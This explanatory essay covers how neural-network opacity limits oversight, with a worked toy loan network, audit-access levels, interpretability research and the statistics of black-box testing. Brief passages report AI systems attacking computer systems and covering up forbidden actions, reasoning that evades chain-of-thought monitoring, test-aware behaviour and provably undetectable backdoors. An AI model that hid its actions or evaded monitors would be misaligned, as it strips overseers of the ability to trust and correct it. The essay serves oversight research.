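# The opacity of neural networks: how it limits oversight and who benefits

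## What makes a neural network opaque, and to whom

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers set by a training process, whereas an ordinary program follows rules written by a programmer. Neural networks score loan applications, analyse medical scans and run chatbots. The people who build one can print out every number in it and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. This is called opacity, and it is relative to a person. A system is opaque to someone who cannot find out why it produced an output, whether the obstacle is a trade secret or the mathematics itself.

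Suppose a woman with an income of 30,000 euros and debts of 20,000 euros applies to her bank for a loan. The bank runs her details through a neural network it bought from a software company, and turns her down. Four parties may want to know why. The applicant wants to know what she could change, or whether to contest the refusal. The bank wants to know whether it has turned away a good customer. The software company needs to find the fault, if there is one, and the financial regulator has to judge whether the bank treats its applicants lawfully.

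In AI governance terms, the software company is the developer, the bank is the deployer, the regulator is an overseer and the applicant is the person affected. In *Interpretable to Whom*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) divide these roles further. They distinguish the bank's counter staff, who operate the system, from the senior staff who decide how the bank will use its output, and they add the earlier borrowers whose records were used to train it. They argue that anyone who asks whether a system is interpretable should also ask "to whom", because each role has its own goals. Some of these goals conflict; for example, a lender may worry that an applicant who understands the model too well will game it.

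### A network of nine numbers

A toy version of the bank's network, with made-up figures, needs only two inputs and two neurons. A neuron is an internal unit that multiplies each input by a number and adds the results to a fixed offset. It outputs the total if that is above zero, and zero otherwise. The multipliers and offsets are the network's weights, which stay the same for every applicant once training is over. A neuron's activation is its output for a particular applicant. A final step combines the two activations into a score, and the bank lends if the score is above zero.

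Here is the whole computation, with amounts in tens of thousands of euros. The last column repeats it for someone with the same debts and a lower income.

| Step | The applicant (income 3, debt 2) | Lower income (income 2, debt 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A: 0.5 × income − 0.2 × debt + 0.1 | 1.5 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.2 | 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7 |
| Neuron B: 0.8 × income + 0.3 × debt − 2.0 | 2.4 + 0.6 − 2.0 = 1.0 | 1.6 + 0.6 − 2.0 = 0.2 |
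| Score: 1.5 × A − 2.0 × B − 0.3 | 1.8 − 2.0 − 0.3 = −0.5 | 1.05 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.35 |
| Decision | Refuse | Lend |

Anyone can check the arithmetic by hand and find that she would have got the loan if she had earned 10,000 euros a year less. At her level of debt, the score rises with income up to 17,500 euros, where neuron B switches on, and then falls. This describes what the network does, but it hardly justifies refusing a woman because she earns too much. Neuron B may reflect a real pattern in the bank's past business, for instance that better-paid people came to this lender only after others had rejected them, or it may reflect a handful of freak records. The network's nine weights have no labels and would look the same in both cases.

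Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a model for predicting death from pneumonia that rated patients as lower risk if they also had asthma. Presumably hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, so more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered their risk.

The weights get their values through a long series of small corrections. The developer starts with random numbers, feeds in records of past loans and compares each score with what the borrower went on to do. Suppose that partway through training the weights are those in the table, and the next record describes a borrower who matches the applicant and who repaid in full. If the target score for a repaid loan is 1, the network's score of −0.5 is too low by 1.5, and the squared error is 2.25. The training program uses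 calculus to find how a small change in each weight would affect that error. For the weight that multiplies neuron B in the final step, the rate of change is 2 × (−0.5 − 1) × 1.0 = −3. The minus sign means that raising the weight slightly would reduce the error, so the program raises it from −2.0 to −1.97, using a step size of 0.01. It corrects the other eight weights in the same way and moves on to more records. Each finished weight is the sum of its starting value and all its corrections, and nobody wrote down a purpose for any of them.

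Real networks differ from this one mainly in size. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI put the weights of its flagship language model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Its predecessor has the same number, arranged in 93 layers with 896 blocks called experts, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Only 16 of the experts process any one fragment of a word, and about 104 billion weights are active for each fragment. A person doing one multiplication per weight, one per second, day and night, would need about 3,300 years to process a single fragment.

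### Three obstacles, four parties

The applicant is plainly in a worse position than the software company, and the model's size alone does not explain why. Burrell's *How the machine thinks*, which covers systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring, distinguishes three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people could not read the model if they had it. The third is a mismatch between the mathematics that training produces and the way people reason, which comes from machine learning itself and the scale at which it operates. In the loan case, these three forms affect the parties very unequally.

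| | Secrecy | Lack of technical skill | Mismatch with human reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Blocks her: she sees only the decision | Usually blocks her | Blocks her |
| Bank | Blocks it if the developer keeps the weights to itself | Often blocks it | Blocks it |
| Developer | No obstacle | No obstacle | Blocks it |
| Regulator | Blocks it unless the law lets it demand access | Depends on whom it can hire | Blocks it |

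A legislature can require disclosure, and people with money can hire experts, but neither measure does much about the mismatch between how a network computes and how people reason. The developer faces that mismatch too, although the developer can run experiments on the network and the applicant cannot. Distinguishing these causes of opacity matters for any claim about who gains from it. If the bank knows more than the applicant only because it has a contract and a technical department, secrecy and money explain her disadvantage, and a better science of neural networks would not remove it.

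Scholars disagree about how basic the mismatch is. In *From Apophatic Interpretability to Accountable Explainability*, Herrera, Gama and colleagues (2026) regard opacity as a structural feature of complex models. It can remain even when every part of a deterministic system is specified, so more disclosure will not remove it. A rival view attributes all inscrutability to power. On this view, whoever controls a system chose to use a tool that others cannot read and must have had some grounds for thinking it fit for the purpose, and the people affected should ask for those grounds. The loan example gives some support to both views, because the bank did not create the complexity inside the network but could have bought a simple points-based scorecard instead.

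A bank could in principle have a team study each refusal for a year, but it won't, and one philosophical definition of opacity takes such practical limits into account. Crooked Timber (2026), an academic group blog, paraphrases the philosopher Paul Humphreys as saying that a process is opaque when the person responsible cannot survey its steps from input to output in time to act. Opacity then depends partly on how the cost of checking an output compares with its value. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering, and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies this to organisations that adopt large language models, the networks behind chatbots. As firms and agencies use these models in their paperwork, steps that someone could once follow disappear, and managers redesign the rest of the process around the model. If the bank had a language model summarise each file before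 scoring, it would add a second opaque step before the first.

### Size, and the order of the lessons

A philosophical analysis of deep networks, meaning networks with many layers, distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot explain why, in general, a given input leads to its output. It is training-opaque when they cannot explain how the training data led to its particular weights. The analysis then tests five properties that people have blamed for opacity by adding them one at a time to a model that everybody can follow, such as a short decision tree (a chain of if-then questions). If the model becomes unreadable, the added property is enough to cause opacity.

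Three of the five properties fail the test. Neural networks compute with continuous quantities instead of yes-or-no values, but so does a decision tree that checks whether someone is taller than 1.80 metres. They are nonlinear, meaning that a change in the input need not produce a proportional change in the output, but so is an income tax with a threshold, which taxpayers can still understand. Nobody chose in advance what their neurons would stand for in the outside world, but people easily work with compound quantities such as mass, the product of volume and density, and a decision tree that used one would still be easy to read.

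Size is enough for inference-opacity, because a tree with a million branches is as hard to hold in memory as a network. The remaining property, incremental training, means adjusting the weights after each small batch of records, and it is enough for training-opacity. Even a network with two weights is training-opaque, because the records arrive in a random order that developers seldom keep, and another order could have led to other weights. (Incremental methods that guarantee the same result in any order are exceptions.) The toy loan network has training-opacity without inference-opacity, since a person can work out by hand what it does but not how neuron B came about.

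One objection is that neural networks have all five properties at once, and the combination might make them opaque. The response in the analysis is that other learning methods share most of these properties, and that the literature contains no example of a small model that is inference-opaque. Its bold hypothesis is that no such model exists.

Experiments on very small networks give some reason to doubt that hypothesis. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks with two inputs and two layers of two to five neurons each to compute simple logical functions, then searched for every explanation that met the field's standards. Each explanation combines a circuit, a portion of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, with a reading of what each neuron in the circuit stands for. One network with three neurons per layer had learned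 the function "one or the other but not both". It contained 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent readings each, giving more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. In the wider experiment, no network had exactly one explanation, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the layers grew from two neurons to five.

How much this matters depends on what an explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to predict or steer a network may not care that several explanations fit equally well. They also found fewer competing explanations when they trained one network on several functions at once, which is closer to how large models learn. But when they trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that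 anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show why. This is a problem for the bank, because two competent analysts could give it contradictory explanations of its own network that both pass every test. The analysts can't rely on single neurons instead, because researchers still dispute how often one neuron in a large model does one job.

A small network can therefore be easy to compute and hard to explain, and whether it counts as "interpretable" depends on what the word means. Lipton complained that researchers across the field call their models interpretable without defining the term, and that they mean different things by it. He separates three kinds of transparency. Simulatability means that a person could work through the entire model in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that every part has a plain description, such as "blood pressure over 150" for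 one branch of a tree. Algorithmic transparency means that people understand the training method well enough to know where it will end up. The toy loan network is simulatable, as the table showed, but its neurons have no plain description and its training has no guaranteed outcome. A post-hoc explanation is separate from all three kinds of transparency. It is an account of a decision that a separate method computes afterwards, and it may be useful without describing how the model works. It may also be plausible and wrong.

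A linear model, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, can be opaque in some of the same ways, so replacing a neural network with one, as is often advised, doesn't guarantee interpretability. If the model has thousands of inputs, nobody can simulate it, and if those inputs are heavily processed, its weights lose their plain meaning. Even the weight on a familiar input can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Linear models do keep one clear advantage, which is that their training leads to a known result. When a vendor tells the bank that its product is interpretable, the bank learns very little until it asks which of these properties the vendor means.

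### Checking a decision and answering for it

A human loan officer is opaque too. People misjudge their own motives, and nobody can print out the steps that led an officer to reject an applicant. The analysis that attributes opacity to size even ranks networks as less opaque than people, since a technician can record a network's every computation and, with a complete training history, could trace where its weights came from. This comparison has some merit, but an applicant can argue with an officer. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* argues that a person who persists can question a flawed human judgement, appeal it and sometimes overturn it, whereas an algorithm makes millions of decisions a day, more than the usual ways of contesting them can handle. On this view, AI replaces one kind of opacity with another that leaves people with weaker remedies.

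Remedies depend on both oversight and accountability, which people often confuse. Oversight is checking what a system does, before or during its use, with the power to correct or stop it. Accountability is the duty to justify the system's conduct and bear the consequences. In the loan case, the regulator oversees the system and the bank is accountable for it. Tomsett and colleagues draw a similar distinction between examiners, who audit or investigate a system, and executors, who are responsible for the decisions. The clerk who tells the applicant the outcome is neither, because senior staff decided beforehand how the bank would act on a score. It is not always clear who the executor is. For a system that advises doctors, Tomsett and colleagues debated among themselves whether the executor was the doctor or the patient, who makes the final choice of treatment.

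Opacity harms regulators and banks differently. A regulator may have the power to stop a harmful system but never learn that it has reason to. A bank may have to answer for rejecting an applicant when it cannot itself justify the decision, which becomes a legal problem wherever the law entitles the applicant to reasons.

What either of them can find out depends first on what they are allowed to see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines four kinds of access, and the toy network shows how much the differences between them matter.

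| Kind of access | What it includes | What a regulator could learn about the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sending inputs of one's own choice and seeing the outputs | At the same level of debt, the bank lends to people who earn 20,000 euros and refuses those who earn 30,000 |
| Grey-box | The same, plus some internal information, such as output probabilities | How narrowly the applicant failed |
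| White-box | The weights, activations and architecture, with the ability to train the model further | Neuron B causes the reversal |
| Outside-the-box | Facts about how the developer made the model and how others use it: training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Whether the old loan records contain such a pattern, and whether the developer ever noticed |

Casper and colleagues add an intermediate arrangement, "de facto" white-box access, in which an auditor may run any analysis on the model but cannot copy the weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defines the categories differently. It counts the source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access, and treats the kinds of access as steps towards being able to rebuild the system from scratch. It sets black-box access as the minimum for any audit because such access yields evidence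 about the specific system, and because an auditor can ask a model the same question thousands of times with small variations, which a hiring manager or loan officer would not tolerate.

More access to a model does not automatically make it less opaque. Everyone who downloads Moonshot AI's model has white-box access to it, but they still face 2.8 trillion unlabelled numbers. The applicant lacks even black-box access, because she cannot choose the inputs or try again with a different income. She gets only one output, the rejection of her own application.

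United Nations University calls this kind of unequal knowledge a new axis of power. Judging that claim requires knowing how much of the inequality comes from opacity and how much from older causes. For example, the bank has more money than the applicant, the developer has trade secrets to protect, and some models stay closed for fear of misuse. The claim also leaves open what opacity prevents auditors, regulators, courts and applicants from doing, and who is harmed and who benefits as a result.

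## How far researchers can now read the inside of a network

Anyone with white-box access to a network can record the activation of every neuron for any input. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those activations represent. The simplest method is to run a large collection of texts or images through the network, pick out the ones that activate a particular neuron most strongly, and look for what they have in common. If they are all pictures of dogs, the neuron probably detects dogs.

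For years this method usually failed. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. When Anthropic scored the neurons of a small language model in 2023, the median neuron got 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, according to *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) by Cammarata, who started the project.

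### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The leading explanation was the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Each concept corresponds to a combination of neurons, and each neuron belongs to many combinations. Suppose a network has four neurons and uses a different pair for each concept, so it can represent six concepts. Cat faces activate neurons 1 and 2, car fronts activate 1 and 3, and four other concepts use the remaining pairs. Neuron 1 then responds to three unrelated concepts, so researchers can't make sense of it by studying it alone.

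The pair still identifies the concept as long as only one concept is present. If all four neurons are active, the input might contain the concepts for pairs 1–2 and 3–4, or those for pairs 1–3 and 2–4, and a researcher can't tell which from the activations. The scheme therefore suits concepts that seldom occur together. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because most concepts are absent from any given sentence.

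Early evidence suggested that models represent only some features in superposition. A study listed by MATS, a research training programme, searched for more than 100 features in seven language models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The early layers represented many features through combinations of neurons, but some neurons in the middle layers each seemed dedicated to a single higher-level feature.

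If superposition is right, researchers have to find the combinations before they can read anything. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train for this purpose. Its units, called features, usually outnumber the neurons they describe. It turns a list of activations, x, into a list of feature strengths, f, and then tries to rebuild the original list from them:

- Encoding: f = max(0, E(x − b) + c)
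- Decoding: x̂ = Df + b
- Training loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

E and D are tables of weights, b and c are offsets, and x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and λ sets the penalty for each active feature.

In the four-neuron example, a picture of a cat's face gives x = (1, 1, 0, 0). Suppose the autoencoder has one feature for each pair of neurons, with a weight of 1 on both neurons and an offset of −1. Suppose also that b is zero. The cat-face feature comes to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Only neuron 1 of the car-front feature's pair is active, so that feature comes to 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. None of the other four features rises above zero. Decoding the active feature gives back (1, 1, 0, 0) exactly. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.1.

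Another autoencoder could copy each neuron into its own feature. It would rebuild the list just as well, but with two active features, its loss would be 0.2. The penalty pushes training towards the feature for cat faces. In practice, the number of active features is awkward to train on because it changes in jumps, so developers substitute something smoother, such as the sum of the feature strengths.

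Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (2023) used this approach to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The features still needed labels, which people or other models supplied by looking at the texts that activated them.

The rebuilt activations are only approximate, and the errors can make a model's predictions much worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing a language model's activations with those rebuilt by one of the best autoencoders of the time. The model's predictions usually became as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate came from a forum comment and relied on extrapolation, but it covered only one autoencoder in one layer, and following a computation through the network requires several.

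Researchers can also find meaning where there is none. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparent brain activity that predicted the emotions shown, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes similar results in AI. Sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks that still have random weights and so have learned nothing. Because a convincing explanation is therefore not enough, the paper proposes treating each one as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives.

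### Following a computation from input to output

To explain an answer, researchers need to know which features are involved and how one leads to another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed a way to draw these connections as a diagram. Each layer of a language model usually has two components. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons then processes the information at each position. The method replaces the blocks of neurons and leaves attention unchanged.

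The replacement is a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to predict a block of neurons' output from its input. For an 18-layer test model, the largest version had 10 million features. On prompts where the original model gave the right next token (a word or a fragment of one) with less than 80% confidence, this version chose the same token half the time.

Half is too low for studying the original model, so the team patches the replacement for each prompt. It adds the remaining error at each step as a separate item and fixes attention at the values that the original model computed. The patched version then gives exactly the original output, although it may still compute it differently. With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on another is the activation of the earlier feature times the weight that connects the two. The team can add up these effects, draw them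 as arrows, and discard the weak ones. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the items in the diagram and reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%.

In one example, the test model was given the N and had to finish the acronym for an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. It answered "DAG". The diagram showed three main paths to a feature that promoted this answer. They started at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" and passed through features for each word's first letter. The word "National" had hardly any effect in the diagram. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mattered by directing the model's attention, which their method does not explain.

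The team checked such diagrams by changing a feature's activation in the original model and seeing whether later features and the output changed as predicted. They generally did, with some deviations. But even a pruned diagram often contains hundreds of items and tens of thousands of arrows, and many prompts yield nothing clear. In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the Anthropic team applied the method to its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

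### The dispute over single neurons

Autoencoders and transcoders need extra training and only approximate the network's internal activity. Researchers accepted these drawbacks because they thought individual neurons could not be usefully interpreted, but several groups have challenged that belief since late 2025.

The research organisation Transluce published an early challenge in November 2025, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) set out the evidence the following January. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, unfinished sentences such as "The parents" and measured how much more likely it was to continue with "are" than "is". They then looked for the smallest group of neurons that accounted for the difference. For a good group, setting every neuron outside it to its average activation should preserve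 the difference, and doing the same to the neurons inside it should remove the difference. About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, making the explanation as compact as one using autoencoder features.

Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because the comparisons used the combined output of a block of neurons, which mixes the neurons together. Circuits built from the neurons' activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from that output, and a better method for estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with autoencoders. Besides subject–verb agreement, an easy grammatical task, Arora and colleagues traced how the model answered a two-step question that required going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

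An October 2026 essay by Cammarata argues that the field misread its most important evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped to find some of that evidence, retrained InceptionV1, the image model used in much of the early work. The new version had the same size and training data, but added architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the last layer, where the original had almost no interpretable neurons, 99–100% were now easy to interpret. Smaller versions did not mix unrelated things either. They had one neuron for cars in general where larger versions had several for particular kinds of car.

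On this account, a neuron that looks polysemantic often began by detecting one concept and then extended to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the final neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated triggers. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata notes that the estimate depends on how strong an activation must be to count and on what qualifies as one job, and calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

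Goodfire followed with more controlled measurements in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which, like Moonshot AI's models, splits its neurons into groups called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the experts each time the model ran, its prediction error, or loss, rose by only 2.9%. They also traced what drove each neuron and how later parts of the model used it, and found that most neurons had a single function or one that far outweighed the rest.

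They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this an easy test, because a description can be too broad and still pass. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and replaced its activations with ones the other model predicted from the description. For strong activations, the predictions repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Weak activations are harder to describe, but they also affect the output less.

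The other November study came from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which funds research projects. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and to prompts about the author of the Gospel of John. It makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, although it would look polysemantic if judged only by what activates it. In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

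They read these contributions with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that the lens averages over many positions in a text, some of which add a lot of noise, so the 1% figure depends on an imperfect technique.

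Much of the disagreement over whether neurons do one thing or several depends on whether people count the patterns a neuron responds to or its effects on the output. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system for describing neurons that its developers tested on three open models, starts from the observation that many neurons respond to several distinct patterns, and it gets better descriptions by treating the patterns separately. The "John" neuron has two triggers but is tied to one output word, so it fits both that observation and the claim that neurons usually do one thing. The triggers would matter for screening inputs, and the word for explaining an output.

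### More neurons in larger models

All the sparsity figures from Goodfire's November study came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss as Goodfire and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In all four families of dense models, which use every neuron for every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many for each token.

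| Model family | Smallest and largest model, in weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's own model also needs a larger share of its neurons under a stricter count. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which processes every token, out of the pruning. Once inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with the 7.8% Goodfire reported. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the necessary share to 12%.

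Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more selective than they are. A component called the router decides which tokens go to which expert, so an expert's neurons receive tokens that have already been sorted. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method in two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

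This doesn't refute Cammarata's 90%, because each neuron could be readable even if many are needed, and inneratom-ai has not yet published its planned test of the labels. But readability is less useful when so many neurons are involved. A person who spent one second on each of 286,000 neurons would need more than three days to get through a single token. Automated labelling can do that work, but somebody then has to make sense of 286,000 labels.

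### What labelled neurons leave unexplained

In the toy loan network from the previous section, neuron B switches on for applicants with high incomes and debts. That label is correct but doesn't explain why the network counts the neuron against them. An explanation of a decision has to show how the parts combine, and researchers have made less progress on this. Even tiny networks trained on simple logical functions contained dozens of circuits that worked equally well. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that the field has no settled account of what a circuit is, and that people mistake this deep problem for a technical detail. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

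A description of past behaviour may also fail on new inputs, which is where an overseer most needs it. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but asks which texts its results came from. The post proposes trying the descriptions on gibberish, on prompts designed to break a model's safety training, and on patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. It also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Goodfire's accuracy against random text doesn't meet that standard, because it shows that a description matches a neuron, not that it predicts what the whole model will do.

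It is also uncertain how far the results carry over to closed models. Cammarata reports similar findings in open models with trillions of weights, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, so size alone is probably no barrier, but architecture may be. The InceptionV1 experiments suggest that design choices made for other reasons can make an unreadable layer readable, and presumably the reverse. The developers of the leading closed models do not publish their designs, so outsiders cannot tell whether those designs make layers easier or harder to read.

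### Why the largest teams changed their aims

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now favours research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also studies what Lindsey calls model cognition at several levels of abstraction, without insisting on starting from the smallest parts.

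Developers may be losing a way to check their models that is easier than inspecting activations. They have relied heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, developers will have to inspect activations.

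The other pressure comes from past incidents. AI systems, Claude among them, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what was going on inside the model at the time, and they can't wait for a complete theory of neural networks. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called the older ambition of near-complete understanding "basically fucking useless" for a project on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Running the model on a single pair of prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other did work.

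Work on single neurons may still be useful in this more practical programme. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons from open-weight models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they helped auditors find hidden behaviour.

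In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) say that researchers too rarely make comparisons with ordinary alternatives like these. They argue that the field has enough methods but lacks a standard for judging whether a finding is useful. They propose that a finding should lead someone to make a specific decision they would not otherwise have made, and that researchers should test whether the decision improves anything outside interpretability. They would keep exploratory work, some of which has later proved useful. For example, an early account of how blocks of neurons store information prompted methods for editing what a model has learned.

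Orgad and colleagues blame the shortage of useful findings partly on incentives. Journals and conferences accept papers that introduce new methods without requiring an application, and reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable enough. Many studies also use small models and look at a single next token, whereas real users ask for whole documents. When researchers do compare methods, simple ones often work better. In one benchmark for steering language models, writing a better prompt or training the model a little further often worked better than interpretability techniques.

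A good finding can go unused because the people who need it can't apply it. Using the tools requires detailed knowledge of model internals, and the results often come in a form that doesn't help them. Learning that layers 7 and 9 interact does little to help a developer find a fault, and a map of active pixels doesn't show a radiologist whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant signs. Most of the methods also require access to a model's weights and activations, so outside researchers mainly apply them to open-weight models, even though the field exists in large part because of worries about powerful closed models.

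## What an audit can establish from outside and from inside

Most outsiders have only black-box access to closed models, and testing a model this way requires no understanding of its neurons or circuits. If an auditor sends thousands of inputs and the model never fails, the auditor can use statistics to estimate an upper limit on how often it will fail in use, provided that the test inputs resemble the ones it will receive in use.

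### How much a clean record proves

Let p be the share of inputs on which the model fails. The chance that it passes one randomly chosen test is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. By the usual convention, this is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

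(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If an auditor runs n tests and finds no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above that limit, fewer than 5% of such audits would find no failures. The 95% therefore describes the method, not the probability that this particular model is safe.

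| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

Ten thousand clean tests still allow a failure rate of 0.03%, or up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. That rate would be excellent for wrong dates in history answers, but it could be ruinous for a model that can make payments from a company's account. To rule out more than one failure in a billion uses, an auditor would need three billion clean tests, which is more than the number of uses.

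A single failure among the n tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n. If the developer then retrains the model to fix the fault, the count of tests restarts from zero, because the earlier tests were of a different model.

The limit also applies only to inputs like the ones tested. The toy loan network from the first section refuses anyone with debts of 20,000 euros who earns more than about 24,100 euros. An auditor who sent it 10,000 applications with those debts and incomes between 11,000 and 24,000 euros would see it approve them all. The limit of 0.03% would be correct for that range of incomes, but the network would still refuse the woman who earns 30,000.

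Tests can also cover the right range of requests in the wrong proportions. Suppose a model always fails on a certain kind of request, which makes up one in a million test inputs but one in a thousand real ones. A set of 10,000 tests has a 99% chance of containing no such request. The auditor would then report an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate, when the true rate in use is 0.1%, or a million failures in a billion uses.

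Attackers look for inputs that break a model's safety training and then reuse them, so a failure too rare to turn up in random tests can happen every time an attacker tries. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors have to guess which inputs matter because there are too many to test. Black-box methods have therefore been unreliable at finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat safety training, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger.

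Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of querying will reveal. They also proved that, for models trained in certain ways, even an auditor with the weights cannot detect the backdoor.

### When the model can recognise a test

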